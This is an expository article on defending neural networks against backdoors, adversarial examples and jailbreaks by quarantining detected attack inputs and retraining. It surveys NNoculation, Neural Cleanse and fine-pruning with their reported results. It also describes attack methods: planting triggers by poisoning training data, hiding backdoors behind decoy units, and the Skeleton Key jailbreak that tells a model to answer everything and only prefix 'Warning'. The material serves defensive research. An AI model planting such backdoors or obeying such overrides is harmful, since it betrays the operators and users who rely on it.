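# Repairing Vulnerable Neural Networks by Retraining on Quarantined Adversarial Inputs

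## How detection, quarantine and retraining work together

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network gives the right outputs on a collection of examples. Neural networks classify photographs, screen files for malware and, in large language models, answer questions. An attacker can exploit a network's flaws with an adversarial input, which is any input built to make the network misbehave. One family of defences tries to use these inputs for retraining. A detector flags suspicious inputs while the network is running, and the operator stores them in a quarantine. The operator then retrains the network, or a filter in front of it, on the quarantined inputs.

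Retraining on quarantined inputs is appealing because it lets the defender use samples of an attack instead of guessing beforehand what it will look like. It is less clear whether this removes the weakness or only stops the attacks that supplied the samples. That depends a good deal on where the weakness came from.

### Three kinds of adversarial input

An adversarial example is an ordinary input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a normally trained network gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a recipe that takes a single step. For an image x with the true label y, they work out how the network's error J changes as each pixel changes, and then shift every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the error:

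η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the weights and η for the pattern added to the image. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on GoogLeNet, a photograph classifier, with an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that the network classified the resulting picture of a panda as a gibbon. Nobody had tampered with GoogLeNet, and they attributed the weakness to the way networks add up many inputs. If a unit has n inputs with weights of average size m, shifting each input by ε in the worst direction changes the total by εmn, so a change too small to see in any one pixel becomes a large change in the output when there are enough pixels.

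A backdoor, by contrast, is a hidden behaviour that someone plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted one in a classifier of American traffic signs. They pasted a small yellow square onto training images of stop signs, relabelled those images "speed limit", and trained the network as usual. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered images, so a buyer who tested it on ordinary photographs would have noticed nothing. When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

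A jailbreak is a prompt that an attacker writes to make a language model give answers its developers trained it to refuse. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) collects several. In one, called Skeleton Key, the attacker tells the model to change its policy so that it fulfills every request and only adds the word "Warning" before anything harmful. In another, the attacker writes the forbidden request in a cipher.

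The most important question for repair is whether somebody planted the weakness. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, distinguishes backdoors from adversarial examples in two ways. An attacker has to insert a backdoor into the network, and the same trigger then works on any image, whereas an adversarial alteration is specific to one image. The second distinction is too strict, since Gu and colleagues mention earlier work on "universal" perturbations, single patterns that fool a network on many different images. The first distinction holds, and Gu and colleagues also describe adversarial examples as bugs in networks that nobody has sabotaged.

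A backdoor is a specific target for repair because every attack that uses it must contain its trigger, or one of a handful of triggers. Even a few caught inputs therefore narrow the search greatly. Adversarial examples and jailbreaks, by contrast, exploit weaknesses that nobody planted or has listed. A hundred caught examples are only a sample from a space of unknown size, and it isn't clear what a complete repair would consist of.

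### From a caught input to a retrained network

Suppose a firm has bought and deployed the sabotaged sign classifier, and someone starts sticking yellow notes on stop signs. The defence runs in a loop.

The detector first has to flag the odd images. It can use different signals, such as disagreement between two versions of the network or the output of a small classifier that examines a language model's internal activity. Detection need not be instant. Peng and colleagues assume that the operator can recognise a successful jailbreak only after the answer has gone out, because answers stream in real time or because a human checks them. The loop therefore can't protect the first people who meet a new attack, though it can help later ones.

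The firm then sets the flagged images aside until it has enough. The number needed varies widely. Veldanda, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *NNoculation*, wait for 200 images, while Peng and colleagues start from as few as one example of each jailbreak strategy. Next, each input needs its correct label, which for a photograph is the class the network should have given.

A few hundred inputs are a small training set, so the defender usually generates more that resemble them. Peng and colleagues have a language model summarise how a caught jailbreak works and then write versions of it aimed at other harmful requests, a thousand for each strategy. The extra examples should resemble real attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two control networks on handwritten digits with added random noise of the same size as their adversarial changes. These networks still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of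 adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% for a network with no special training.

Retraining mixes the new examples with ordinary data, since a network trained only on attacks for a while tends to get worse at its normal task. The firm then puts the retrained network back into service, and the process repeats when the detector catches another unfamiliar sticker.

### Why the label is the hard step

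In ordinary adversarial training, the defender makes each adversarial example by altering a training image of known class, and gives it the same label as the original. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to having a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points". An image caught while the network is in use comes with no labelled original to copy from. The network's own answer can't serve as the label either, because that answer is suspect and training on it would strengthen the attack.

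A person can take one second to label a photo of a stop sign with a note stuck to it, so hand-labelling may be sensible for a few hundred images. It works less well for a face-recognition system with a thousand people on file, where the labeller may have no idea who is wearing the sunglasses. Veldanda and colleagues avoid this problem by using the quarantined images only to learn what the trigger looks like, then adding it to clean images that already have labels. This depends on the trigger working on any image. An adversarial alteration that fits one photograph is mostly useless on another, so the defender would have to compute new alterations for labelled images, and the quarantined input would contribute little beyond a hint about the attacker's method.

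Labeling a jailbreak takes little work because the right response is always to refuse, so the defender only needs to mark the prompt "unsafe". *Test-Time Immunization* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) stores each detected jailbreak with a refusal and trains the language model on the pair. It also uses the detected prompt to train the detector, treating the prompt with its harmful answer as an example of a jailbreak and the prompt with a refusal as a normal example.

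The detector's output becomes the training label. If the detector flags a harmless question by mistake, the operator trains the model to refuse it, and no later step corrects the error. Yu and colleagues mix ordinary questions and answers into the retraining data to keep the model from refusing too much. This limits the damage but doesn't remove the wrong labels.

### What gets retrained

The operator can most obviously retrain the network itself. "Repair" here means changing a network's weights, by retraining or by pruning (deleting some of its units), in a way meant to stop it misbehaving on adversarial inputs. The operator can also retrain the detector, as Yu and colleagues do. If the detector relies on the network's internal activity, changing the network can make the detector unreliable. Yu and colleagues avoid this by having the detector use a middle layer of the network and retraining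 only the layers after it.

A language model can also be protected by a guard, a separate classifier that screens the model's inputs or outputs. Peng and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and compare retraining the guard with lighter measures, such as blocking a list of text patterns or showing the guard the most similar past attacks each time it assesses a new prompt. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction for image classifiers, between a filter that blocks inputs with a known trigger and a patch to the network. A filter can be updated quickly and with little compute, but it leaves the model behind it as vulnerable as before, so a low rate of successful attacks on a guarded system doesn't show whether anyone has repaired the model.

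### Measuring the attack, the network and the quarantine

Two measures turn up in nearly every experiment. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, define them as probabilities over a set of test images. Clean accuracy is the chance that the network f gives an ordinary image x its true label y:

clean accuracy = Pr[f(x) = y]

Attack success rate, or ASR, is the chance that an image with the trigger gets the label the attacker wants, where T is the operation that adds the trigger:

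ASR = Pr[f(T(x)) = attacker's target]

Experimenters usually report attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy as percentages. For jailbreaks, ASR is the percentage of attempts that get a forbidden answer, but research groups count these differently. Yu and colleagues count every answer that doesn't open with a stock refusal phrase, while Peng and colleagues have another language model judge whether a prompt draws out a harmful response, so comparing their percentages directly would be unwise. Instead of clean accuracy, both groups measure how often the system refuses harmless requests.

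Neither ASR nor clean accuracy means much alone, since even a network that outputs random noise has a very low ASR. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reran a selection of published backdoor defences on ImageNet-1K, which contains more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Only one defence kept the ASR low and clean accuracy high. The others either left the backdoor working or made the classifier far less accurate. Yet in their review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, clean accuracy was reported for only about 48% of the defences at AI conferences and 39% of those at security conferences.

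A loop that retrains on its own catch needs a further measure, quarantine precision: the share of quarantined inputs that really are adversarial. If a fraction a of all traffic is adversarial, and the detector flags a fraction t of adversarial inputs and a fraction f of legitimate ones, then

quarantine precision = a·t / (a·t + (1 − a)·f)

The false-alarm term, (1 − a)·f, is the main problem because legitimate inputs normally far outnumber adversarial ones. An early detector in *Neural Trojans* (2017) flagged 99.8% of adversarial inputs but also 12.2% of legitimate ones. If 100 of 10,000 inputs were adversarial, it would quarantine nearly all 100 along with about 1,208 legitimate inputs, for a quarantine precision under 8%. If one input in five were adversarial, as Veldanda and colleagues assume in most of their experiments, precision would be 67%. For even half the quarantined inputs to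 be adversarial at one attack per hundred inputs, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 12.2% to about 1%.

The same detector can fill a useful quarantine in a laboratory and a nearly worthless one in service, only because attacks are rarer there and false alarms make up more of what it flags. If the detector misses an attack, that input never reaches the quarantine, and the operator has no sample of it to retrain on.

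### Four tests of a repair

The easiest way to test the retrained network is to repeat the same attack, using new images and the same sticker. Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarial training at least partly passes this kind of test. Training on adversarial examples from their one-step method reduced the error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Passing shows only that the defender has patched a known attack. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) repeats a rule from a checklist by Carlini and colleagues that defenses should not be tested only with the attacks used in training.

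Stopping an unseen attack of the same type is harder. Peng and colleagues test for this in their benchmark by holding back an altered variant of every jailbreak strategy. For instance, a guard that has learned from requests in a Caesar cipher or ASCII code is then tested on requests in Morse code. For a backdoored classifier, the unseen attack might be a second trigger in the same network. How much passing the test shows depends on how different the new attack is from the old one, and testers have a lot of freedom in choosing that difference. Abad and colleagues found that researchers rely on old attacks with visible, fixed triggers; the newest of the five most commonly used attacks dates from 2021.

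An adaptive attacker knows the defence and changes the attack in response. Under the definition in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), the attacker starts work after the defender has completely specified the defence, and learns of any changes the defender then makes. This standard is demanding for a system that retrains every few weeks, because each redeployment is a new defence to which earlier results no longer apply. The same paper recommends trying many attacks on each image and counting the defence as beaten on that image if any of them works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also asks evaluators to assume an attacker who knows how the defence works, and to attack the whole system end to end.

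The retraining step in a quarantine loop seems open to an older kind of attack from network security. Gu and colleagues recall the case of Autograph, a program that updated its own signatures of malicious traffic. Researchers showed that an attacker could feed it inputs that led it to adopt signatures matching harmless traffic, which they called an allergy attack.

For about 58% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed, the designers had considered an adaptive attacker to some extent. That figure probably makes the field look stronger than it is. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen of the published defences they tested, even though the designers had attempted adaptive tests of their own.

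The last test is for traces of the backdoor inside the repaired network. A network may stop responding to the trigger but retain most of what it learned about it. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) use what can be called a retuning test. They train the repaired network briefly on a small set of images, a few of which carry the trigger, and watch how fast the backdoor returns. A network that never had the backdoor learns very little of it in that time, so a quick return means that traces survived the repair. For comparison, they use exact purification, which is retraining on correctly labeled inputs that carry the real trigger. A defender who has to guess the trigger cannot do this, but a quarantine with perfect precision and perfect labels would supply those inputs.

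## The NNoculation experiments on backdoored image classifiers

Veldanda and colleagues built the fullest early version of this loop, NNoculation, in 2020 and 2021. They tested it on image classifiers they had backdoored themselves, so they knew every trigger and could measure how well each repair worked. The defender in their experiments has only the suspect network and a small validation set of clean, correctly labelled images, and doesn't know what the trigger looks like or whether there is one.

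### What earlier repairs had to guess

Before the first attack, the defender has no example of the trigger, so earlier repair methods assumed either where the backdoor sits in the network or what its trigger looks like.

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, guessed that a backdoor occupies units that stay dormant on clean images. They ran clean images through a network, recorded how strongly each unit in its last convolutional layer responded, and deleted units one by one, starting with the least active. They stopped once clean accuracy dropped by more than 4%. On a face-recognition network with a backdoor triggered by a pair of sunglasses, pruning cut the attack success rate from 99% to 0%. Pruning worked less well on networks for spoken digits (77% to 13%) and traffic signs (98% to 35%).

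Liu and colleagues then found a way around their own defence. An attacker can delete the dormant units, train the backdoor into the units that remain, and then put the deleted ones back as decoys. A defender who prunes the least active units then removes only decoys. On the face-recognition network prepared this way, pruning lowered the ASR only after clean accuracy had fallen below 23%.

They responded by pruning the network and then retraining it briefly on clean images, which they called fine-pruning. If the backdoor shares units with normal behaviour, clean images activate those units and retraining can change them. Retraining alone is weak against an ordinary backdoor, because gradient descent doesn't change the weights of a unit that no training image activates. On the spoken-digit network, retraining alone reduced the ASR from 77% to 43.5%, whereas fine-pruning reduced it to 2%. The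 traffic-sign network still had an ASR of 28.8% after fine-pruning, although in that test any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the trigger is small. Their method, Neural Cleanse, takes each class in turn and searches for the smallest patch that makes the network assign clean images to that class. A patch consists of a pattern Δ and a mask m, which gives every pixel a value between 0 (keep the original image x) and 1 (replace it with the pattern):

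A(x, m, Δ) = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For a suspected target class yₜ, the search looks for the m and Δ that minimise

ℓ(yₜ, f(A(x, m, Δ))) + λ · |m|

Here ℓ is the network's error in assigning the patched images to the target class, |m| is the size of the mask, and λ sets the weight given to mask size. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, it is probably the attacker's target, and the patch is an estimate of the trigger. This method fails for large triggers. On 32-by-32-pixel images of German traffic signs, the target class no longer stood out once the real trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels.

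Wang and colleagues added their estimated trigger to a fifth of a set of clean images, left the labels unchanged, and retrained the network for a single pass over the set. They also ran two controls, one with the real trigger in place of the estimate and one with clean images only. On a network that recognises 1,283 people from YouTube videos, the attack success rate before repair was 97.2%. It fell to 6.7% with the estimated trigger and to 0% with the real one, while clean images alone left it at 95.1%. On digits and traffic signs, the estimate did about as well as the real trigger. The control with the real trigger is a case of exact purification, and it suggests that a defender who had real triggers would do at least as well as one who estimated them, even accurately.

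The difference is much larger when the guess is poor. Veldanda and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on eight backdoored networks, and it identified the attacker's target in only two. For a face-recognition network with sunglasses as the trigger, its estimates had the wrong size, shape and colour. Even with the correct target supplied, it reduced the attack success rate on that network only to 38.09%. Fine-pruning reduced the rate to 30.12%.

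An attacker can choose almost any trigger but must include it in an input to the network to use it. Veldanda and colleagues therefore search for the trigger only after the network is deployed.

### A rough repair before deployment

NNoculation builds its trigger detector from a first, partial repair of the network. The defender retrains the network on the validation images and noisy copies of them, all with correct labels. Like a trigger, random noise alters an image without altering the right answer, though it looks nothing like a trigger such as sunglasses. The network therefore has to learn to rely on the parts of the image that the noise left alone. Noise also activates a wider range of units than clean images do, so retraining can change weights that Liu and colleagues found were left unchanged by retraining on clean images alone.

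The defender also raises the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. A high rate moves them further from the values the attacker supplied, but it also damages some of what the network had legitimately learned.

The defender can't know beforehand how much noise to add or how far to raise the learning rate, so they try a grid of settings. Veldanda and colleagues used noise levels from 10% to 60% in steps of ten, each with several learning rates, the lowest being the rate from the network's original training. Measuring ASR requires the trigger, which the defender doesn't have, so they choose a setting by clean accuracy and accept a loss of about three percentage points.

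Clean accuracy only loosely indicates how well a setting suppresses the backdoor. In a grid from an earlier draft of the study, again for a face-recognition network with a sunglasses trigger, two settings gave almost the same clean accuracy, 94.66% and 94.81%, but ASRs of 81.14% and 53.55%. The highest learning rate in that grid, with 10% noise, reduced the ASR to 0% and clean accuracy to 90.6%. A defender willing to give up that much accuracy could have disabled the backdoor before deployment, but would have had no way to tell that it was disabled.

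### Quarantining disagreements

The defender now runs both the original network and the repaired one on each incoming image, and quarantines any image on which their outputs differ. If a stranger wears the sunglasses, the original network outputs the name of the attacker's target. If the first repair works on that image, the repaired network outputs a different name, and the defender quarantines the image.

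The first repair therefore only has to work some of the time. In Veldanda and colleagues' main experiment on the sunglasses network (YouTube-SG), it reduced the ASR from 99.98% to 35.22%, so the two networks would disagree on about 65% of pictures with the trigger. The other 35% would fool both networks and would not be quarantined, but every attack uses the same sunglasses, so the defender can still learn the trigger from the quarantined pictures.

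The results of Veldanda and colleagues also allow a rough estimate of quarantine precision, though they did not make one themselves. The estimate depends on how often the two networks disagree on images with the trigger and on clean ones. For YouTube-SG, they disagree on about 65% of images with the trigger. The first repair lowered clean accuracy from 97.89% to 94.18%, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 3.7% if the networks disagree on a clean image only where the repair has turned a right answer into a wrong one. The estimate also assumes that live traffic resembles the test images. The same rates also give the number of real attacks expected among the 200 quarantined images that NNoculation waits for, and the length of the wait.

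| Share of traffic with the trigger | Quarantine precision | Real attacks among 200 quarantined images | Incoming images needed to collect 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 81% | 163 | about 1,250 |
| 4% | 42% | 85 | about 3,250 |
| 1% | 15% | 30 | about 4,640 |

These precisions are on the high side, because 3.7% is the lowest possible false-alarm rate. Two networks can't disagree on an image that both get right, so the rate is at most the sum of their error rates, or 7.9%. At that rate, precision would be 67%, 25% and 8%.

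The main experiments use the heaviest of these attacks, at 20% of traffic. Veldanda and colleagues also varied the share for YouTube-SG and found that the ASR after the second repair was close to zero once the trigger appeared in more than 4% of images. By the estimate above, more than half of the quarantine would be false alarms at that point, so retraining tolerates substantial contamination.

They conclude that an attacker must either attack rarely and achieve little or attack often and supply the defender with samples. This argument is persuasive for an attacker who profits from volume, but less so for someone who needs a face-recognition lock to open once. At one attack per hundred images, 10,000 images would include 100 attempts, and about 35 of those would fool even the network after its first repair.

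### Learning to add the trigger

The quarantine now contains pictures of people in sunglasses, mixed with false alarms, and none of these pictures has a trustworthy label. But the defender does have labelled pictures of people without sunglasses, and wants to add sunglasses to them.

Veldanda and colleagues found that subtracting the average clean image from the average quarantined image reveals a trigger that always sits in the same place. This worked poorly when the trigger's position varied, as it does with a Post-it note on a traffic sign. They also wanted a method that makes no assumption about how the attacker adds the trigger, since some triggers, such as photographic filters, change the whole image.

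The NNoculation researchers chose CycleGAN, a method for translating images from one style to another. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, where they turned horses into zebras and summer views of Yosemite into winter ones. CycleGAN doesn't need matching pairs of images, such as the same horse with and without stripes. This makes it suitable for quarantined images, because the defender has no matching photograph of each attacker without the sunglasses.

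CycleGAN trains two generative adversarial networks (GANs) at once. Each GAN has a generator, which produces images, and a discriminator, which learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. In NNoculation, generator G turns clean images into images like those in the quarantine, and generator F does the reverse. Discriminator D_V learns to distinguish G's output from real quarantined images, and D_U learns to distinguish F's output from real clean images.

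The full training objective, which *Paired and Unpaired Image to Image Translation using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2025) sets out, has three terms. With u for a clean image and v for a quarantined one, it is

L = L_GAN(G, D_V) + L_GAN(F, D_U) + λ · L_cyc(G, F)

L_cyc(G, F) = E_u[ ‖F(G(u)) − u‖₁ ] + E_v[ ‖G(F(v)) − v‖₁ ]

The two L_GAN terms measure how well each generator fools its discriminator. The last term, weighted by λ, is the cycle-consistency loss. It is the sum of the absolute pixel differences between an image and the result of passing it through both generators, averaged (E) over the images in each collection.

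The cycle term is important for repair. Without it, G could turn every clean face into the same captured face, and the discriminator would not penalize it. The cycle term does penalize this, because F could not recover the original faces from that one image. G can keep the cycle loss low by preserving each face and adding the sunglasses. The new image still shows the person named on its label, so it can be used for retraining.

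Veldanda and colleagues trained the CycleGAN on 200 quarantined images and 500 clean ones for 200 passes. This took about five hours on a desktop computer with one graphics card, and the classifier can stay in service during training. Using 1,000 quarantined images instead of 200 gave closer reconstructions of the trigger, but they found the closer match unnecessary. Similarly, Wang and colleagues' estimated triggers had missing pixels and odd colours but still reduced the ASR to 6.7% or less.

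False alarms do different harm here than when a language model learns to refuse whatever the detector flagged. The labels come from the validation images, so false alarms can't put wrong labels into the training data, but they can weaken the trigger that CycleGAN learns to reproduce. CycleGAN learns whatever distinguishes its two collections of images, so if most quarantined images are merely blurry or badly lit faces, sunglasses are only a small part of the difference. In sample pictures for YouTube-SG, Veldanda and colleagues began to see good sunglasses when 6% of traffic carried the trigger, and the results became more reliable as the share rose.

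In the last step, the defender runs clean validation images through G and retrains on the output, using the original labels. Veldanda and colleagues retrain both the original network and the first repaired one, then redeploy the pair to quarantine new inputs on which they disagree.

### Results on nine networks

The main experiments used eight networks. A ninth, trained on the much larger ImageNet dataset, was used to test whether the method scales. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR, both in percent. For networks with three triggers, the ASRs are listed in the order sunglasses, lipstick, eyebrow highlighter.

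| Network and trigger | As supplied | After the first repair | After retraining on the quarantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, pixel pattern | 97.76; 95.91 | 95.30; 0 | 96.21; 0 |
| Small photographs, yellow triangle and red square together | 87.71; 99.9 | 83.60; 4.36 | 84.14; 2.31 |
| German traffic signs, Post-it note (GTSRB-PN) | 95.46; 99.82 | 92.90; 13.37 | 93.01; 0 |
| German traffic signs, "Gotham" photo filter | 95.08; 90.06 | 93.26; 3.28 | 92.30; 3.24 |
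| Faces, sunglasses (YouTube-SG) | 97.89; 99.98 | 94.18; 35.22 | 92.03; 0 |
| Faces, lipstick | 97.19; 91.51 | 93.99; 32.34 | 93.15; 0 |
| Faces, three triggers with one target | 95.84; 100 / 92.2 / 92.2 | 92.81; 0 / 36.5 / 3.1 | 92.37; 0 / 1.86 / 0 |
| Faces, three triggers with three targets | 95.93; 100 / 91.5 / 91.4 | 92.20; 13.6 / 30 / 7.1 | 91.48; 1.2 / 0 / 0 |
| ImageNet, red square | 71.88; 100 | 69.14; 43.45 | 68.27; 0 |

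After both repairs, the ASR is below 4% on every network and 0% on most. Retraining on the quarantine made the largest difference for the sunglasses, the lipstick and the red square, where the first repair had left between a third and nearly half of attacks working. On the handwritten digits, the first repair had already brought the ASR to 0%. For the photo filter, retraining on the quarantine changed the ASR by 0.04 points and lowered clean accuracy by almost a point.

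The two repairs together lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 points on average across the eight main networks. The loss was greatest on YouTube-SG, at 5.86 points. That network's error rate rose from 2.11% to 7.97%, so it misidentified nearly four times as many people without sunglasses as before. The repair was still well worth making, because the validation set for faces has only nine pictures per person, and a defender who trained a new network on those alone would lose about 17 points.

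A repaired network can have an ASR of 0% and still misidentify people in sunglasses, as long as it doesn't classify them as the attacker's target.

Two further tests used subtler attacks. In one, the attacker added the trigger only to training images that already belonged to the target class, so no label was wrong. In the other, the trigger was invisible to the eye. The attack success rate (ASR) ended at 0% in both. With the invisible trigger, the first repair had already reduced it to 0%, before the system had quarantined any inputs.

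Excluding runs in which Veldanda and colleagues told a rival defence the attacker's target, no rival they tested beat NNoculation on both attack success rate and clean accuracy on any of the eight main networks. The comparison isn't quite fair to Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning, however, because both work before deployment, without access to attack inputs. The results support the idea that captured triggers are valuable to a defender, but they don't show that Neural Cleanse makes poor use of the information it has.

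### Where the repair failed

NNoculation depends on its validation images at each stage. For YouTube-SG, when Veldanda and colleagues kept only a quarter of these images, about two per person, the final attack success rate (ASR) was 33.71% and clean accuracy was 85.58%. The ASR was 11.12% with half the images and 2.31% with three quarters.

The quarantine was probably part of the problem. With a quarter of the images, the first repair left the ASR at 87.37%, so only about 13% of attacks produced a disagreement. By the same arithmetic as before, the quarantine's precision with 20% of traffic poisoned would be about 54% instead of 81%. The defender also had fewer clean faces to add sunglasses to, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The defense held up much better on ImageNet, where the final ASR was still 0% with a quarter of the validation set, about six images per class.

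The procedure failed a second time when Veldanda and colleagues removed both the noise and the high learning rate from the first repair for the traffic signs with a Post-it trigger. This left ordinary retraining on clean images, after which the ASR was still 98.34%. The rest of the procedure, run as usual, reduced it only to 74.54%. The original and retrained networks can have disagreed on at most about 2% of images with the Post-it, and a rough calculation suggests that fewer than half the quarantined images had one. When they left out only the noise, the first repair reduced the ASR to 36.79% and the second to 0%.

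Veldanda and colleagues say that retraining on the quarantine works even if the repair before deployment "does not significantly reduce ASR". The YouTube-SG result partly supports this. Without the noise and the high learning rate, the first repair left the ASR at 98.14%, and the second still reduced it to 4.82%, though clean accuracy ended at 85.09%. The Post-it result contradicts the claim. It isn't clear why the two networks behaved differently, but the note appears in a different place on each sign, which may make it harder to learn from a handful of examples. A trigger that the first repair barely affects can leave the quarantine without enough good samples, and the defender would have no ASR measurement to reveal the problem.

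### Attackers who change their method

Veldanda and colleagues also tested the defence against two attackers who know about it. One adds noise to the images while planting the backdoor, so that the network has already been trained on noisy images before the first repair. For the network whose trigger combines a triangle and a square, the first repair left an ASR of 25.51%, compared with 4.36% against the ordinary attack. Retraining on the quarantined inputs then reduced the ASR to 1.88%, with clean accuracy at 80.14%.

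The other attacker holds back a trigger, which tests more directly whether the repair removes a vulnerability or only stops attacks already seen. The experiment used the face-recognition network with three triggers, each with its own target. The attacker starts with lipstick and eyebrow highlighter, and uses the sunglasses only after the defender has retrained.

| Stage | Lipstick ASR | Eyebrow highlighter ASR | Sunglasses ASR | Clean accuracy |
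|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first repair | 30% | 7.12% | 13.77% | 92.13% |
| After retraining on lipstick and eyebrow highlighter | 0% | 0% | 6.67% | 91.51% |
| After retraining on sunglasses as well | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91.31% |

Retraining on the first two triggers halved the attack success rate of the sunglasses trigger, which the defender had not yet caught, to one in fifteen. The rate fell to zero only after the attacker had used the sunglasses and the system had quarantined enough examples.

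The fall from 13.77% to 6.67% could mean that learning to ignore make-up helped the network ignore sunglasses. It could equally be a side effect of further training, which tends to weaken a backdoor whatever the images show. Telling these explanations apart would require a second copy of the network, retrained for just as long on images with neither trigger. The test is also fairly easy, because all three triggers are worn on the face and the first repair had already weakened the sunglasses backdoor from 100% to under 14%.

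Wang and colleagues saw something similar when they repaired a network using guessed triggers. They planted nine triggers in a traffic-sign network, all identical white squares in different positions with the same target class. One round of Neural Cleanse found and patched only one of them, but three rounds brought the attack success rate of all nine below 5%. Repairing one trigger therefore seems to weaken similar triggers without reliably disabling them.

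Each later round also works only if the two deployed networks still disagree. Both have now been retrained, and if a new trigger fooled both on the same pictures, those pictures would never reach the quarantine. In the test with three triggers, the networks evidently still disagreed often enough about images with sunglasses. But an attacker who had planted a dozen triggers could still expect each one to work until the system had collected 200 more images and the defender had trained a CycleGAN for another five hours.

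Veldanda and colleagues leave stronger adaptive attacks to future work and name several other limits. They tested only image classifiers, and adding noise to pixels has no obvious counterpart for text. The defender needs enough computing power to train a CycleGAN. All their backdoors came from poisoned training data, but an attacker who supplies the network could also edit its weights by hand to evade the repair. Liu and colleagues similarly could not rule out that an attacker might find starting weights from which fine-pruning's retraining on clean images leaves the backdoor in place.

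## Experiments with other detectors and other repairs

NNoculation builds its detector from a partial repair, so a weak repair usually produces a weak detector. When the procedure failed on traffic signs, it was hard to tell how much of the failure came from the detector and how much from the retraining. Changing the detector while keeping the repair fixed separates the two effects.

Guan, Liang and He (2023) ran this comparison in *Test-Time Backdoor Defense via Detecting and Repairing*. Their defender has even less to work with than NNoculation's. It has only a backdoored classifier and 100 unlabeled images from live traffic, about ten of which contain the trigger, and no clean validation set.

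### Two ways to find the triggered images

One detector they tried was TeCo, an existing method that corrupts each image in several ways, for instance with blur or noise. For every kind of corruption, it records how severe the damage has to be before the network changes its answer. An ordinary image tends to withstand the different kinds about equally well, whereas a trigger may survive one and break under another. TeCo's score is the spread of the recorded severities:

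score = deviation(sev₁, sev₂, …, sevₙ)

Guan and colleagues flagged the ten images with the highest scores.

They also designed their own detector, detection during pruning (DDP). It takes one image at a time, deletes the units that respond most strongly to it, and counts how many of the 100 images then get a different answer. If the chosen image has the trigger, the deleted units probably include those that carry the backdoor, so the network's answers for the other triggered images change too. If it is an ordinary image, the backdoor mostly remains, and only the answers for ordinary images change.

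The difference between the two counts can't be large, because disabling the backdoor changes the answers for at most ten images. To keep other changes from hiding this difference, DDP doesn't prune units that matter to the batch as a whole, and it stops pruning when accuracy falls below a set level. Guan and colleagues flagged the six images with the highest counts.

### Pruning by Shapley value

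The repair looks for units that matter to the backdoor and to little else. How strongly a unit responds to triggered images is a poor guide, because some normal units respond strongly too. Guan and colleagues use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the credit for a result among the players who produced it. The players here are the network's n units, and the result V is either attack success rate (ASR) or accuracy. The value of unit i is

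φᵢ = (1/n) · Σ_S P_S · [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)]

P_S = s! · (n − s − 1)! / (n − 1)!

The sum covers every set S of units that excludes unit i, and s is the number of units in S. The term in square brackets is how much V rises when unit i is added to S. The weights make φᵢ the average of this rise over all the orders in which the units could be added.

Suppose a backdoor always works when units A and B are both present and never works otherwise, while unit C is very active but irrelevant. A comes after B in half of all orders, and adding it then makes the backdoor work, so A gets a value of 50 percentage points. B gets the same, and C gets zero.

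A real network has thousands of units, far too many to calculate the values exactly, so Guan and colleagues estimate them from about 40 random orders. For each order, they remove units one by one and stop once the network's performance has collapsed.

They calculate two values for each unit, one for ASR using the flagged images and one for accuracy using the whole batch. They prune the units that rank high for ASR and low for accuracy. This gives some protection against false alarms. An ordinary image among the flagged ones will make some normal units look important to the backdoor, but those units should also rank high for accuracy and so not be pruned.

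Both calculations need labels, and Guan and colleagues use the network's own predictions. Measuring ASR requires the attacker's label, which is what the backdoored network predicts. Retraining on these predictions would be the mistake described earlier, since it would teach the network the attacker's label. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the network's predictions are right about nine times in ten.

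Fine-tuning the network after pruning, using the images that the detector didn't flag, could preserve the backdoor. DDP flags only six images, so at least four of the ten triggered ones remain among the other 94. If the network's own outputs were used as labels, those images would be labeled with the attacker's target. Guan and colleagues warn that even a very small share of such images can preserve the backdoor. Pruning alone avoids this risk because it only removes units, but the defender would need some clean data to restore the lost accuracy.

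### When the detector fails

Guan and colleagues tested seven backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and six on Tiny-ImageNet, which is harder to classify. The table covers two of their three network designs, PreAct-ResNet18 and VGG19. Each cell gives average clean accuracy followed by average ASR, both in percent.

| Network and images | Before repair | Pruning after TeCo | Pruning after DDP |
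|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 92.31; 88.18 | 89.35; 1.55 | 89.67; 2.32 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 89.88; 85.40 | 87.45; 65.59 | 87.57; 2.64 |
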